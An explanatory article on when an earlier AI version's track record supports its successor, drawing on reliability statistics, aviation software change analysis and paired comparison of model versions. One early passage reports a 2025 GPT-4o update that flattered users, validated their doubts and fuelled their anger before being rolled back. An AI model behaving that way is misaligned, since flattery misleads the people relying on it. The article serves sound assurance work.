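# When an earlier AI version's track record counts as evidence for its successor

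## What a track record shows and what an update puts in doubt

An AI system's track record is the count of its successes and failures over a period of use or in a set of representative tests. Organisations use such records to decide what work to give a system and how closely to check it. But developers soon replace most AI systems with new versions, sometimes after a few weeks, and someone then has to decide how much of the old record still counts. Engineers who assess safety software for nuclear plants and railways faced the same problem decades before AI developers did, and much of the theory comes from them.

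In statistical terms, a track record is a sample of one system's performance in one setting. It supports an estimate of how often that system will fail if it keeps working in that setting. An update produces a different system with its own failure rate, and on the day of release nobody knows whether that rate is lower, about the same or much higher.

### What makes a new version

A version is one configuration of everything that can affect the system's answers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the parts: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), document retrieval, tools, misuse classifiers and safety filters, the settings for generating answers, and the software and hardware that the system runs on. A change to any of these makes a new version,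 even if the public name stays the same.

A model's name often stays the same when the system behind it changes. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of a fingerprint field that OpenAI supplies with its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months, none of six model names, including dated snapshots, matched one configuration consistently enough to serve as a reference. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an external test in which researchers queried 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities behind a single word-fragment of output. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Neither kind of change necessarily means worse answers, but a customer may have a year's record under one name without knowing how many systems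 produced it. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes the resulting mistake, in which a developer tests "the model", a customer uses "the model", and people take the shared phrase as evidence that the two are the same thing.

An update that retrains the weights can clearly change how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. In wide use, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to roll it back three days after the release.

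Smaller edits can do damage too, even when they leave the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic made two such edits to Claude Code, its programming tool, in March and April 2026. In April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but the company ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and it reversed that too after users found the tool less intelligent.

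The evidence is mixed on how much a model's performance depends on its scaffold, meaning its tools and the surrounding code. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual workflows, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92% of tasks at the first attempt in one scaffold and 70% in another, while GLM-5.1's success rate changed by less than one percentage point. On the coding tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success and the choice of model only 2.7%. Most of what the analysis could explain came from the tasks themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that the scaffold's influence depends heavily on the benchmark. An assessor therefore cannot assume that changing the tools is harmless in general, but has no reason to presume the worst either.

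Safeguards are the easiest part to overlook because they sit outside the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model but different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, a track record from one month may describe a system that is no longer available the next.

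### A reviewer with two misses in a thousand

Suppose a company uses an AI reviewer to catch defective cases, such as faulty changes to its software. The reviewer's miss rate is the share of defective cases that it passes. Reliability engineers call this kind of measure a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on a randomly drawn request. The old version missed 2 of 1,000 known defective cases, and the new version has so far missed 0 of 100. The company requires 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

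The new version looks better because it missed nothing, but a reviewer that misses 2% of defects would still catch 100 in a row about 13% of the time. The standard way to account for this starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the miss rate before seeing the data. The data turn the prior into a posterior, which describes what the assessor should believe afterwards. To meet the company's requirement, the posterior must give at least 95% probability to miss rates below 1%.

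For counts of misses the calculation is short. Let p be the miss rate, and suppose that each defective case is an independent draw with the same chance p of a miss. The probability of r misses in n cases is then proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. If the prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), its density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution:

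Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

This is the beta-binomial update, in which misses add to the first number and catches to the second. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses it with the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the same update for small tests of language models. The more familiar error bars, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), shrink to zero width when a test produces no failures, which wrongly implies that 0 misses in 100 would prove the reviewer perfect.

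With the uniform prior, the new version's results give Beta(1, 101). Under that posterior, the probability that the miss rate exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁰¹, which falls to 5% when x is about 2.9%. So the assessor can be 95% sure that the new version misses fewer than about 2.9% of defects, but only about 64% sure that it misses fewer than 1%. The new version's results are too few to establish much about miss rates this low, so on their own they neither meet the requirement nor show that the new version is worse than the old one.

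| Results counted | Posterior | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Probability that the miss rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version alone, 0 of 100 | Beta(1, 101) | 2.9% | 64% |
| Old version alone, 2 of 1,000 | Beta(3, 999) | 0.63% | 99.7% |
| Both together, 2 of 1,100 | Beta(3, 1099) | 0.57% | 99.9% |

### Full credit and no credit

In the bottom row of the table, the old record gets full credit, so every old case counts as if the new version had handled it. This is equivalent to using the old version's posterior as the new version's prior. The new version then easily meets the requirement, and it would have done so before any testing, because the probability based on the old record alone is 99.7%.

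Pooling 1,000 old cases with 100 new ones can hide the evidence that should stop the release. Suppose the new version had missed 3 of its 100 cases, fifteen times the old rate. The pooled record would be 5 misses in 1,100 cases, and the posterior would still give a 96% probability that the miss rate is below 1%, so the new version would pass. Judged on its own results, it would have about a 2% chance of meeting that limit.

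*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that full credit is unsafe even when the new version is certain to be an improvement. Taking the old system's distribution as the prior gives predictions that are too optimistic once the new system has passed its tests, because an improvement can turn a system so bad that testing would have exposed it into one just good enough to pass and still fail in use.

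Giving no credit means starting again from the uniform prior. The new version then needs 298 defective cases without a miss, 198 more than it has, and a single miss raises the total to 472. (The classical method, which uses no prior, requires 299; Littlewood and Wright prove that the two totals always differ by one case.) This may be feasible once, but if one case in fifty is defective, finding 198 more takes about 9,900 ordinary cases, and the count returns to zero at every update. Stricter limits soon make it impractical. For a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a figure of 30,000 demands without failure.

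Ignoring an earlier version's track record is usually cautious, but it can be too lenient when the record includes a failure, because the failure is ignored too. Littlewood and Wright found such a case in the assessment of a nuclear reactor's protection software. The target was a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, which takes 4,602 demands without failure. One proposal for software that failed during the test and was then repaired was to treat it as completely novel and set the same test again. But if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, an assessor who counts all the evidence should ask for 5,635 further demands, over a thousand more than the original test.

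They assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. They concede that a botched repair could make things worse by any amount, which is why the regulator wanted a fresh start. The point still applies to the AI reviewer. If the old version had missed 100 of 1,000 defects, a rule that ignored its record would let its successor qualify on the same 298 clean cases as any other successor.

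The uniform prior also doesn't describe what a sensible assessor believes about an update. It gives even odds that the new version misses more than half of all defects, a strange belief about the successor of a reviewer that missed 2 in 1,000. Engineers disagree about what should replace it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, defends that strictness because software makes many all-or-nothing choices, so a small change can have a large effect. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues that the standard is arguably too Draconian. It says that small changes do sometimes reduce reliability radically, but rarely, and that the old evidence remains relevant,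 "but a little less so".

I find it hard to see these as flatly opposed.

Because of sharp choice points, nobody can infer from the size of an edit that a particular update is harmless. The old record still counts as evidence as long as most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. The hard part, as Salako and colleagues acknowledge, is quantifying how much less relevant it has become. Some methods use a discount weight, which counts each old case as a fraction of a new one. Others start from an improvement claim, which is a stated probability that the new version is no worse than the old.

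### Similar system, similar use, sound counting

Before deciding how much weight to give the old system's track record, an assessor has to settle whether the new system resembles the old one, whether people will use it in the same way, and whether the old results were right. Each question needs its own answer, because a strong answer to one does not make up for a weak answer to another.

Similarity is harder to show for software than for machine parts. Pumps from one production line share a design and wear out in much the same way, but two versions of a program that share nearly all their code may behave differently because of a single line. Model weights are harder still to compare because they have no lines of code to check.

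The way a system is used can change while the system stays the same. Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a talk with the same title as his paper with Littlewood, uses the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example. One input to a software routine took values outside all previous experience, and no channel handled the resulting error. Ladkin and Littlewood's paper adds the case of critical software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A new customer whose inputs match the old ones, except that they occasionally include this combination, will see failures that nothing in the record gave reason to expect. For the AI reviewer, the equivalent would be a new programming language, or staff who start sending it only the difficult cases because the old version did so well on the easy ones.

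Ladkin and Littlewood require that the record include every failure. Records that depend on people filing reports rarely do, and SaRS's *Software Reliability Evaluation* warns of under-reporting and misdiagnosis, especially when a failure is transient. An AI reviewer's misses are hard to count because a defective case it passes looks just like a sound one until something breaks. Only defective cases inform a miss rate, so a year of sound cases correctly passed adds nothing to the estimate. The running example avoids both problems by using cases already known to be defective, but these include only defects that somebody managed to find. If the defects that escape everyone are also harder for the reviewer, the old version's true miss rate was above 2 in 1,000, and the new version's 0 in 100 understates its miss rate for the same reason.

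## Tracing what a change can affect: the method of aviation software

When engineers modify an aircraft's software, they begin by working out which parts of the program the change can affect, rather than what fraction of the old evidence to keep. They verify those parts again, and the rest keeps the approval it already had.

This practice is based on DO-178C, a standard that the US standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent, ED-12C. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software meets its rules, though neither document is law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains how to apply DO-178C to new and changed programs.

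DO-178C gives each program a software level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
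| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

These levels do not correspond to failure rates, because RTCA's committee concluded that no available method of estimating software error numerically deserved enough confidence for aircraft. A level A program instead has a file of evidence that links each requirement to a design, to code and to tests, with no claim like "fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands". An engineer can use those links to follow the consequences of a change.

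### Following one change through a program

The FAA requires a change impact analysis whenever a developer modifies approved software. The analysis traces and documents what the change can affect and what the developer must verify again. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order for certification staff, gives the most detailed instructions. The FAA replaced that edition in 2018, and its *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) now offers a much shorter list, but the older text best shows what the work involves.

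Suppose a program monitors the pressure in an aircraft's hydraulic system. It takes ten readings a second and raises a low-pressure signal after five low readings in a row, which takes at most half a second after a real drop. Pilots complain of false warnings. An engineer proposes changing one number in the code so that the program waits for twenty low readings in a row instead.

The analysis starts with the requirements, one of which is that the crew must see a warning within three seconds of a pressure loss. Twenty readings take two seconds, so the new setting still complies. The engineer then follows the links from that requirement to the design, the code and the test cases, and marks each item that contains the number five.

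Data flow analysis traces where the changed signal goes. In this program, it goes to the cockpit display, a maintenance log and a controller that starts a backup pump. The controller must start the pump within one second. It used to do so with half a second to spare, but will now be a second late. The controller's code hasn't changed, so an engineer who looked only at edited files would have missed the fault. The FAA's best practices therefore include considering the items that a change affects as well as the ones it modifies.

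Control flow analysis checks which components call which others, and in what order. This change leaves the order the same. Memory and timing need checking because the program now stores twenty readings and checks all of them on every cycle. The extra load is tiny, but a computer already near its limits might not have room for it. The FAA's examples of changes that could harm safety include a memory margin that falls below 5% and a timing margin that falls below 10%. They also include changes to the tools that build the program, since a new compiler version can produce different machine code from the same source.

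The last check concerns partitions, the barriers that stop one piece of software from overwriting another's memory or using up its processor time. If the maintenance log runs in its own partition, the monitor cannot crash it, although the log will still record each warning a second and a half later than before. Partitions can also reduce how much proof a component needs. The FAA describes a navigation function running on an operating system the developer bought elsewhere. Losing navigation is a minor failure, but showing a false position is a major one. If the developer can prove that a fault in the operating system can only switch navigation off, the operating system only needs to meet level D.

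The developer then classifies the change as minor or major. The FAA says that counting lines of code cannot settle this, and in this example changing a single number delays a safety function. Reformatting maintenance information, or moving a setting to a value within a range that earlier tests covered, might qualify as minor. The engineer could have argued that this change was minor if the original tests had covered every value from five to twenty. They did not, and the change alters a crew warning and an input to the pump controller. The FAA lists both kinds of change among those that could harm safety.

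A change's class determines how closely the FAA reviews it. Once the FAA agrees that a change is minor, the developer can make it without further oversight, but for a major change the FAA reviews the plan and the results. Developers can also ask the FAA to approve their classification procedure in advance and then use it for every later change. This arrangement is similar to, but more limited than, the plans through which US medical device makers get particular changes authorised in advance.

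Finally, the developer repeats the affected verification. In the example, this means testing the warning's delay and testing the monitor and the pump controller together. The second test fails, so the engineer gives the controller a separate signal that still needs only five low readings. The developer keeps the old test results for unrelated functions.

The program's track record can be split in the same way. Years of flying without a false fuel reading still count as evidence for the fuel gauge, because neither the gauge nor anything that feeds it has changed. The monitor's record of false warnings doesn't count for the new version, because it reflects a rule the program no longer uses. The FAA's order likewise accepts the earlier approval of unaffected portions and treats good service experience as a further reason to think that few hidden errors remain in them.

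### Credit for years in service

DO-178C also lets a developer offer product service history as evidence, usually to make up for something missing from the original development file. The conditions are demanding, and most concern the quality of the service record.

The developer must have kept the software under configuration control for the whole period, so that each hour of service can be matched to a known version. Uncontrolled changes to the program can invalidate the service history. Few customers of a hosted AI model could meet this condition, because the configuration behind one model name changes so often. The developer must also show that users reported problems reliably and that the reports are still available, and must analyse every change made during the period.

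The developer has to show the regulator a plan that defines what counts as an error, how the service hours were added up (for example, whether ten copies of a program running side by side for an hour count as ten hours) and what error rate would be acceptable. Parts of the program that never ran in normal operation may need extra verification, since the service hours provide no evidence about them. If the new operating environment differs from the old one, the developer must verify the software further for the new environment.

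A bad record counts for more than a good one in the FAA's 2017 flow chart for older software. The first step is to check the software's usage history for safety problems, mandatory corrections and open problem reports. If any of these affect safety, the developer needs a plan to resolve them before going on. A clean history only lets the developer move on to the next question, which is whether the software's level is high enough for the new aircraft.

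The 2003 order allowed the reuse of unmodified software only if the new use closely matched the old one. The software had to run on the same type of computer and do the same job, with inputs of an equivalent range and type, at the same software level or a lower one. The FAA gives the example of an air data computer, which calculates speed and altitude from air pressure. A unit approved for piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet is installed in a corporate jet that cruises at 50,000 feet. The software is the same, but its use is so different that the old approval no longer suffices.

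For unmodified software, the identical-system rule of IEC 61508 is hardly stricter than the FAA's order. Once somebody edits the program, however, IEC 61508 disregards the old version's good behaviour, while aviation practice lets the untouched parts keep the credit they already had.

Salako and colleagues find the IEC rule too strict, but they concede the statistical point behind it, that after even a small change the old results are no longer a sample from the process the assessor wants to predict. They add that discarding those results does the most harm when the reliability target is too high for any feasible test to demonstrate alone. Their objection seems right when someone can trace the program's changes, because much of the new version is identical to the old. If nobody can trace them, the assessor needs some other reason to believe that the two versions behave alike.

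### Two changes that nobody traced far enough

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported the following month that the software was part of the inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's position and motion. One routine aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, an old arrangement that made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers left the routine in place because they saw little reason to change software that worked.

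The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The resulting error shut down the backup unit and then, a fraction of a second later, the active one, which ran identical software. The main computer interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they could go.

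The developers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible for the other three, which was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory. But the specification of the reused system did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the system on that trajectory before the flight. Applying the FAA's condition about the range of inputs would have caught the error. An analysis limited to edited code would have missed it, because the relevant code had not changed.

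Boeing changed the software on the 737 MAX without adequately updating the safety analysis. It had added a function called MCAS, which pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser. In the original design, MCAS acted only in steep turns at high speed. It required both high acceleration and a high reading from the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures how steeply the wing meets the air, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall, Boeing extended the function to low speeds. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition, so a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

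The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, found in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, while key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, those tests did not include the faulty sensor reading that would cause it or the other alarms that would sound at the same time. False readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

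A complete change impact analysis of the new limit would have covered the hazard assessment, the sensor inputs and the crew procedures, all of which are on the FAA's list. The method existed and the software was traceable, but the reviewers were working from documents that still described the earlier design.

### Why retraining defeats the tracing

Tracing works on aircraft software because developers build the software to be traceable. An engineer can look up which requirement each piece of code satisfies. Components exchange data only through interfaces listed in the design documents, so the routes by which a change can spread are known. Partitions block some of these routes. When a programmer edits one function, the others remain unchanged.

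A neural network has none of this inside it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes conventional design as work "done by humans for humans". Training, by contrast, produces a design that people cannot read directly or trace to the system's purpose. For example, no group of weights implements the requirement to catch a certain kind of defect.

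Retraining the AI reviewer to fix one error can create another, as a toy version shows. It scores each software change on two features, the amount of code changed (x₁) and the use of security-sensitive functions (x₂), and flags the change when 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ is at least 1. One defective change has x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1.6, so it scores 0.90 and the reviewer misses it. Another has x₁ = 1.8 and x₂ = 0.3, so it scores 1.05 and the reviewer catches it. Retraining on the missed change moves the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. The reviewer now catches the first change, which scores 1.04, but misses the second, which scores 0.90 and which the old version caught.

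A programmer could have fixed the first case with a rule that flags anything with x₂ above 1.5. That rule cannot affect the second case, and anyone can list the cases it does affect. Retraining doesn't produce such a list, because both cases depend on the same two weights.

Larger networks behave in the same way. If training changes each weight wᵢ by a small amount Δwᵢ, the network's output f for an input x shifts by approximately

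Δf(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(x) · Δwᵢ.

The sum runs over all the weights that training changed. The factor in front of each Δwᵢ measures how strongly that weight influences the output, and it depends on the input. The output for a given input is unaffected only if all the terms are zero or cancel out. Some networks use only part of their weights for each input, but retraining normally adjusts the shared weights too.

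The formula means that nobody can tell from the edit which answers will stay the same, whereas the hydraulic engineer could tell that the fuel gauge would be unaffected. Retraining won't necessarily change every answer, since most shifts may be too small to turn a pass into a flag. But a change impact analysis of a retrained network can only show that the change may affect everything the network does, so the developer has to verify all of it again.

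### What aviation is doing about learned components

The aviation bodies have responded by drawing a boundary around the network. SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019. The committee first produced a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, on how and why existing standards fall short. The standard meant to fill the gap, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, introduces the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Assessors treat it as a single entity, while the ordinary software around it stays under DO-178C.

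Under this arrangement, engineers can still trace the effects of a change made outside the boundary. For example, an engineer who changes the display software can show that the change never reaches the model. A change inside the boundary would naturally call for verifying the whole constituent again.

The committee's August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than level C, so it excludes any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A deployed model counts as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, so the scheme could not cover a model that kept adjusting itself in flight.

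SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which tracks the committee's work, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, is due in mid-2027.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, among other things, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. This gives an assessor more changes to look for, because new training data can matter as much as new code. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, with general specifications for assurance, human factors and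 ethics. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

### Changes to an AI system that an assessor can still trace

Many of the changes developers make to an AI system are outside the network, and the aviation method still works for them. A language model's answer depends on its weights, its generation settings and the complete text it receives. If an update changes none of these for a given request, the probability of each possible answer stays the same. The assessor therefore has to find the requests for which at least one of them changes.

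Fixed rules are the easiest changes to trace. Suppose the company with the AI reviewer decides that a person must check every change to its payment code, even if the reviewer passes it. The company can tell from file names which cases the rule affects. Because the rule can only add a check, the new arrangement should miss only cases that the old one also missed. Salako and colleagues use the same reasoning for an independent safety monitor added to an existing system, but allow for rare exceptions in which the addition makes things worse. In the company's case, engineers might stop reading the reviewer's comments once they know that a colleague will also check the code.

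A filter that acts on finished answers is nearly as simple. The developer can run the old and new filters over stored answers and look only at the answers on which they disagree. Filters that act on requests take more work if they send some requests to a different model, as the classifiers of Claude Fable 5 do. When the new filter changes which model answers a request, the developer needs evidence about the model that now answers it.

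Logs show which cases involved a particular tool. Suppose the reviewer uses a separate program to read configuration files, and the company replaces that program. Of the 1,000 known defective cases in the old record, 150 involved the old program, including one of the two misses. The company reruns those 150 and keeps the results of the other 850, which include the other miss. If the rerun produces one miss, the new version has a record of 2 misses in 1,000 cases after only 150 new tests, and the probability that its miss rate is below 1% is 99.7%, the same as for the old version. The new version meets the company's 95% requirement only if the rerun produces at most three misses.

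This depends on the tool affecting only the steps where the logs record its use. Many systems describe each tool to the model in the system prompt, so a new description changes the input of every request, including those that never use the tool. In a long task, the tool's output also becomes part of the model's later input, so everything after the first altered output may differ.

The system prompt belongs in the same category as the weights. The model reads all of it on every request, and no interface confines a sentence's effect to the subject it mentions, so editing one line can change how the model handles other subjects. Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short was about style, but a test score still fell.

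If the company retrains the reviewer, it can't use tracing to carry over any of the 1,000 old results. It can still give the same cases to the new version and see which results have changed.

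## Comparing two versions on the same cases

Once the company has run the retrained reviewer on its 1,000 known defective cases, the new version has its own record, and the old results are mainly useful for showing where the two versions differ. Past cases can't always be rerun. A company may not have kept the inputs from a year of live use, and if an agent worked on real systems, those systems can't be returned to the state they were in.

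When two versions handle different cases, a difference in their results may reflect more than the change of version. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compares versions of ChatGPT using 14,420 real health conversations, each handled by a single model. The differences in safety persisted after the researchers accounted for topic and country. But newer models handled later conversations, so the study could not fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of timing.

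### New errors and repairs

Two misses in 1,000 are too few to show how the comparison works, so suppose instead that the old version missed 20. The company runs the new version on the same cases and gets these counts:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 970 | 10 | 980 |
| Old version misses | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 985 | 15 | 1,000 |

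The 10 cases that only the old version caught are new errors, and the 15 that only the new version caught are repairs. The other 975 cases came out the same both times, so they cannot affect the difference between the versions:

new miss rate = old miss rate + (new errors − repairs) / defective cases

Here that is 2.0% + (10 − 15)/1,000 = 1.5%.

The average has improved, yet 10 of the new version's 15 misses are defects that the old version caught. The old version's record gave no sign of these 10 misses. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) measures how much harm an update does by the share of the new version's errors that fall on cases the old version got right, here two thirds, and calls this share "negative flip impact".

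New errors can do more harm than old ones because people adapt to a system's known weaknesses. Suppose the company's engineers learned which kinds of defect the old version missed and checked for those by hand. All 20 misses were of those kinds, so none reached customers. After the update, the engineers still catch the 5 remaining old misses, but the 10 new ones reach customers, even though the miss rate has fallen by a quarter.

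The improvement might also be luck. McNemar's test (1947) checks this using only the 25 cases whose outcome changed. If the two versions were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to be a repair as a new error. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models this way, computes the exact probability from the binomial distribution. With 25 cases, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 has a probability of about 0.42, so the result is weak evidence of any improvement. For a split of 18 to 7, the probability would have been 0.04. An approximate 95% interval for the change in miss rate runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.5.

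Two versions can disagree on many cases even when McNemar's test gives a high p-value. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines what happens when developers compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision. Compression changed 6.37% of the decisions of one model that judges which of two answers is better. Of the changed decisions, 94 went one way and 96 the other, so accuracy moved by 0.07 percentage points and the test gave p = 0.94. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the two versions were interchangeable.

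When the old version is already very reliable, the test can detect harm but hardly ever improvement. If the old version missed only 2 of the 1,000 cases, as in the original example, and the new version fixed both without adding errors, the test would still give p = 0.5. Six new errors with no fixes would give p = 0.03.

Totals can also hide a problem that affects one kind of case. Suppose all 10 new errors are in one programming language, which supplies 50 of the 1,000 cases, and the old version missed none of those 50. The miss rate for that language has risen from 0 to 20%, and McNemar's test on the 50 cases gives p = 0.002. *CASPER* (2026) argues for comparing versions on groups of related cases, because single cases are too noisy and totals too coarse. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that tests grouped by type of risk could uncover regressions that overall scores missed.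 If an assessor checks many groups, some will look worse by chance. The simplest protection is to divide the significance threshold by the number of groups. With 20 groups, 0.05 becomes 0.0025, and the result for this language would still be significant.

### What agreement between versions can rule out

An assessor can limit the possible damage from an update without knowing which version is right. Let n be the share of defective cases that are new errors, and r the share that are repairs. A reviewer either passes or flags a case, so the versions disagree on a defective case only when one catches it and the other misses it. The share of defective cases on which they disagree is therefore d = n + r, while the miss rate changes by n − r. Since r cannot be negative,

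n − r ≤ n + r = d.

The miss rate cannot rise by more than the share of defective cases on which the versions disagree. In the example, that share, d, is 2.5%, so the miss rate could have risen by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The bound adds nothing for cases already known to be defective, because the company can count the misses. It might be useful on ordinary traffic, where nobody knows the right answers but anyone can run both versions and see whether they agree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a procedure on the general form of the bound, which is that the overall error rate cannot change by more than the rate of disagreement. If the two versions disagree less often than the operator's tolerance allows, the update passes without any labelling. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed this way.

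Because defects are rare, the AI reviewer's miss rate can rise sharply even when the two versions seldom disagree. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary cases (1%) are defective, and the versions disagree on only 100 cases (0.1%). If all 100 disagreements are new errors on defective cases, the miss rate rises by 100/1,000, or 10 percentage points. In general, the miss rate can rise by at most the disagreement rate divided by the share of cases that are defective. With 1% of cases defective, guaranteeing a rise of no more than half a percentage point would require the versions to disagree on no more than 1 case in 20,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 cases with no disagreements.

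Disagreements tend to cluster rather than fall evenly on sound and defective cases, so the miss rate could rise by more than the 0.1 points that an even spread would allow. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures which answers change when developers compress a model. For one of its two models, the questions on which the original was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the set but accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the compression format. If reviewers are also least sure about subtle defects, far more than a proportional share of the disagreements will fall on those defects.

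Overall accuracy is an even weaker safeguard. If 1% of cases are defective, a reviewer that passes everything is still 99% accurate, so an operator who tolerates a one-point fall in accuracy could approve a reviewer that catches nothing. Balachandran's procedure can give separate verdicts for parts of the traffic, such as regions or document types, but not for defective cases, because nobody knows which cases are defective until someone has checked them.

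Disagreements are more useful when engineers inspect them. If the versions differ on 100 of 100,000 cases, engineers can count the new errors and repairs exactly by checking those 100 and ignoring the rest. They should start with the cases that the old version flagged and the new one passes, since only those can be new errors. In Balachandran's tests, updates that needed labels took a median of 327, against 2,906 for labelling a uniform sample of traffic. The guarantee holds only if the operator chooses cases to label without regard to how they turned out, so labelling the cases that users complained about gives a biased answer. The method also needs outputs that can match exactly, so it doesn't cover free text.

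Inspecting disagreements shows which version misses more defects, but not its miss rate, which depends on the total number of defects. For some measures, it can't show which version is better. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, only one of which is truly positive. The first calls all three positive and the second calls none positive, so the second makes one fewer error. Yet either could have the higher F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positives found, because that score also depends on the true labels of the seven items on which they agree.

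### How many right answers real updates lose

Computer vision researchers were counting new errors, the cases an earlier model got right and its successor gets wrong, before language models became widespread. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these errors "negative flips" and measures them as a share of all cases. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that accuracy reveals little about them. If one model is right on 90% of cases and its successor on 91%, they may disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%.

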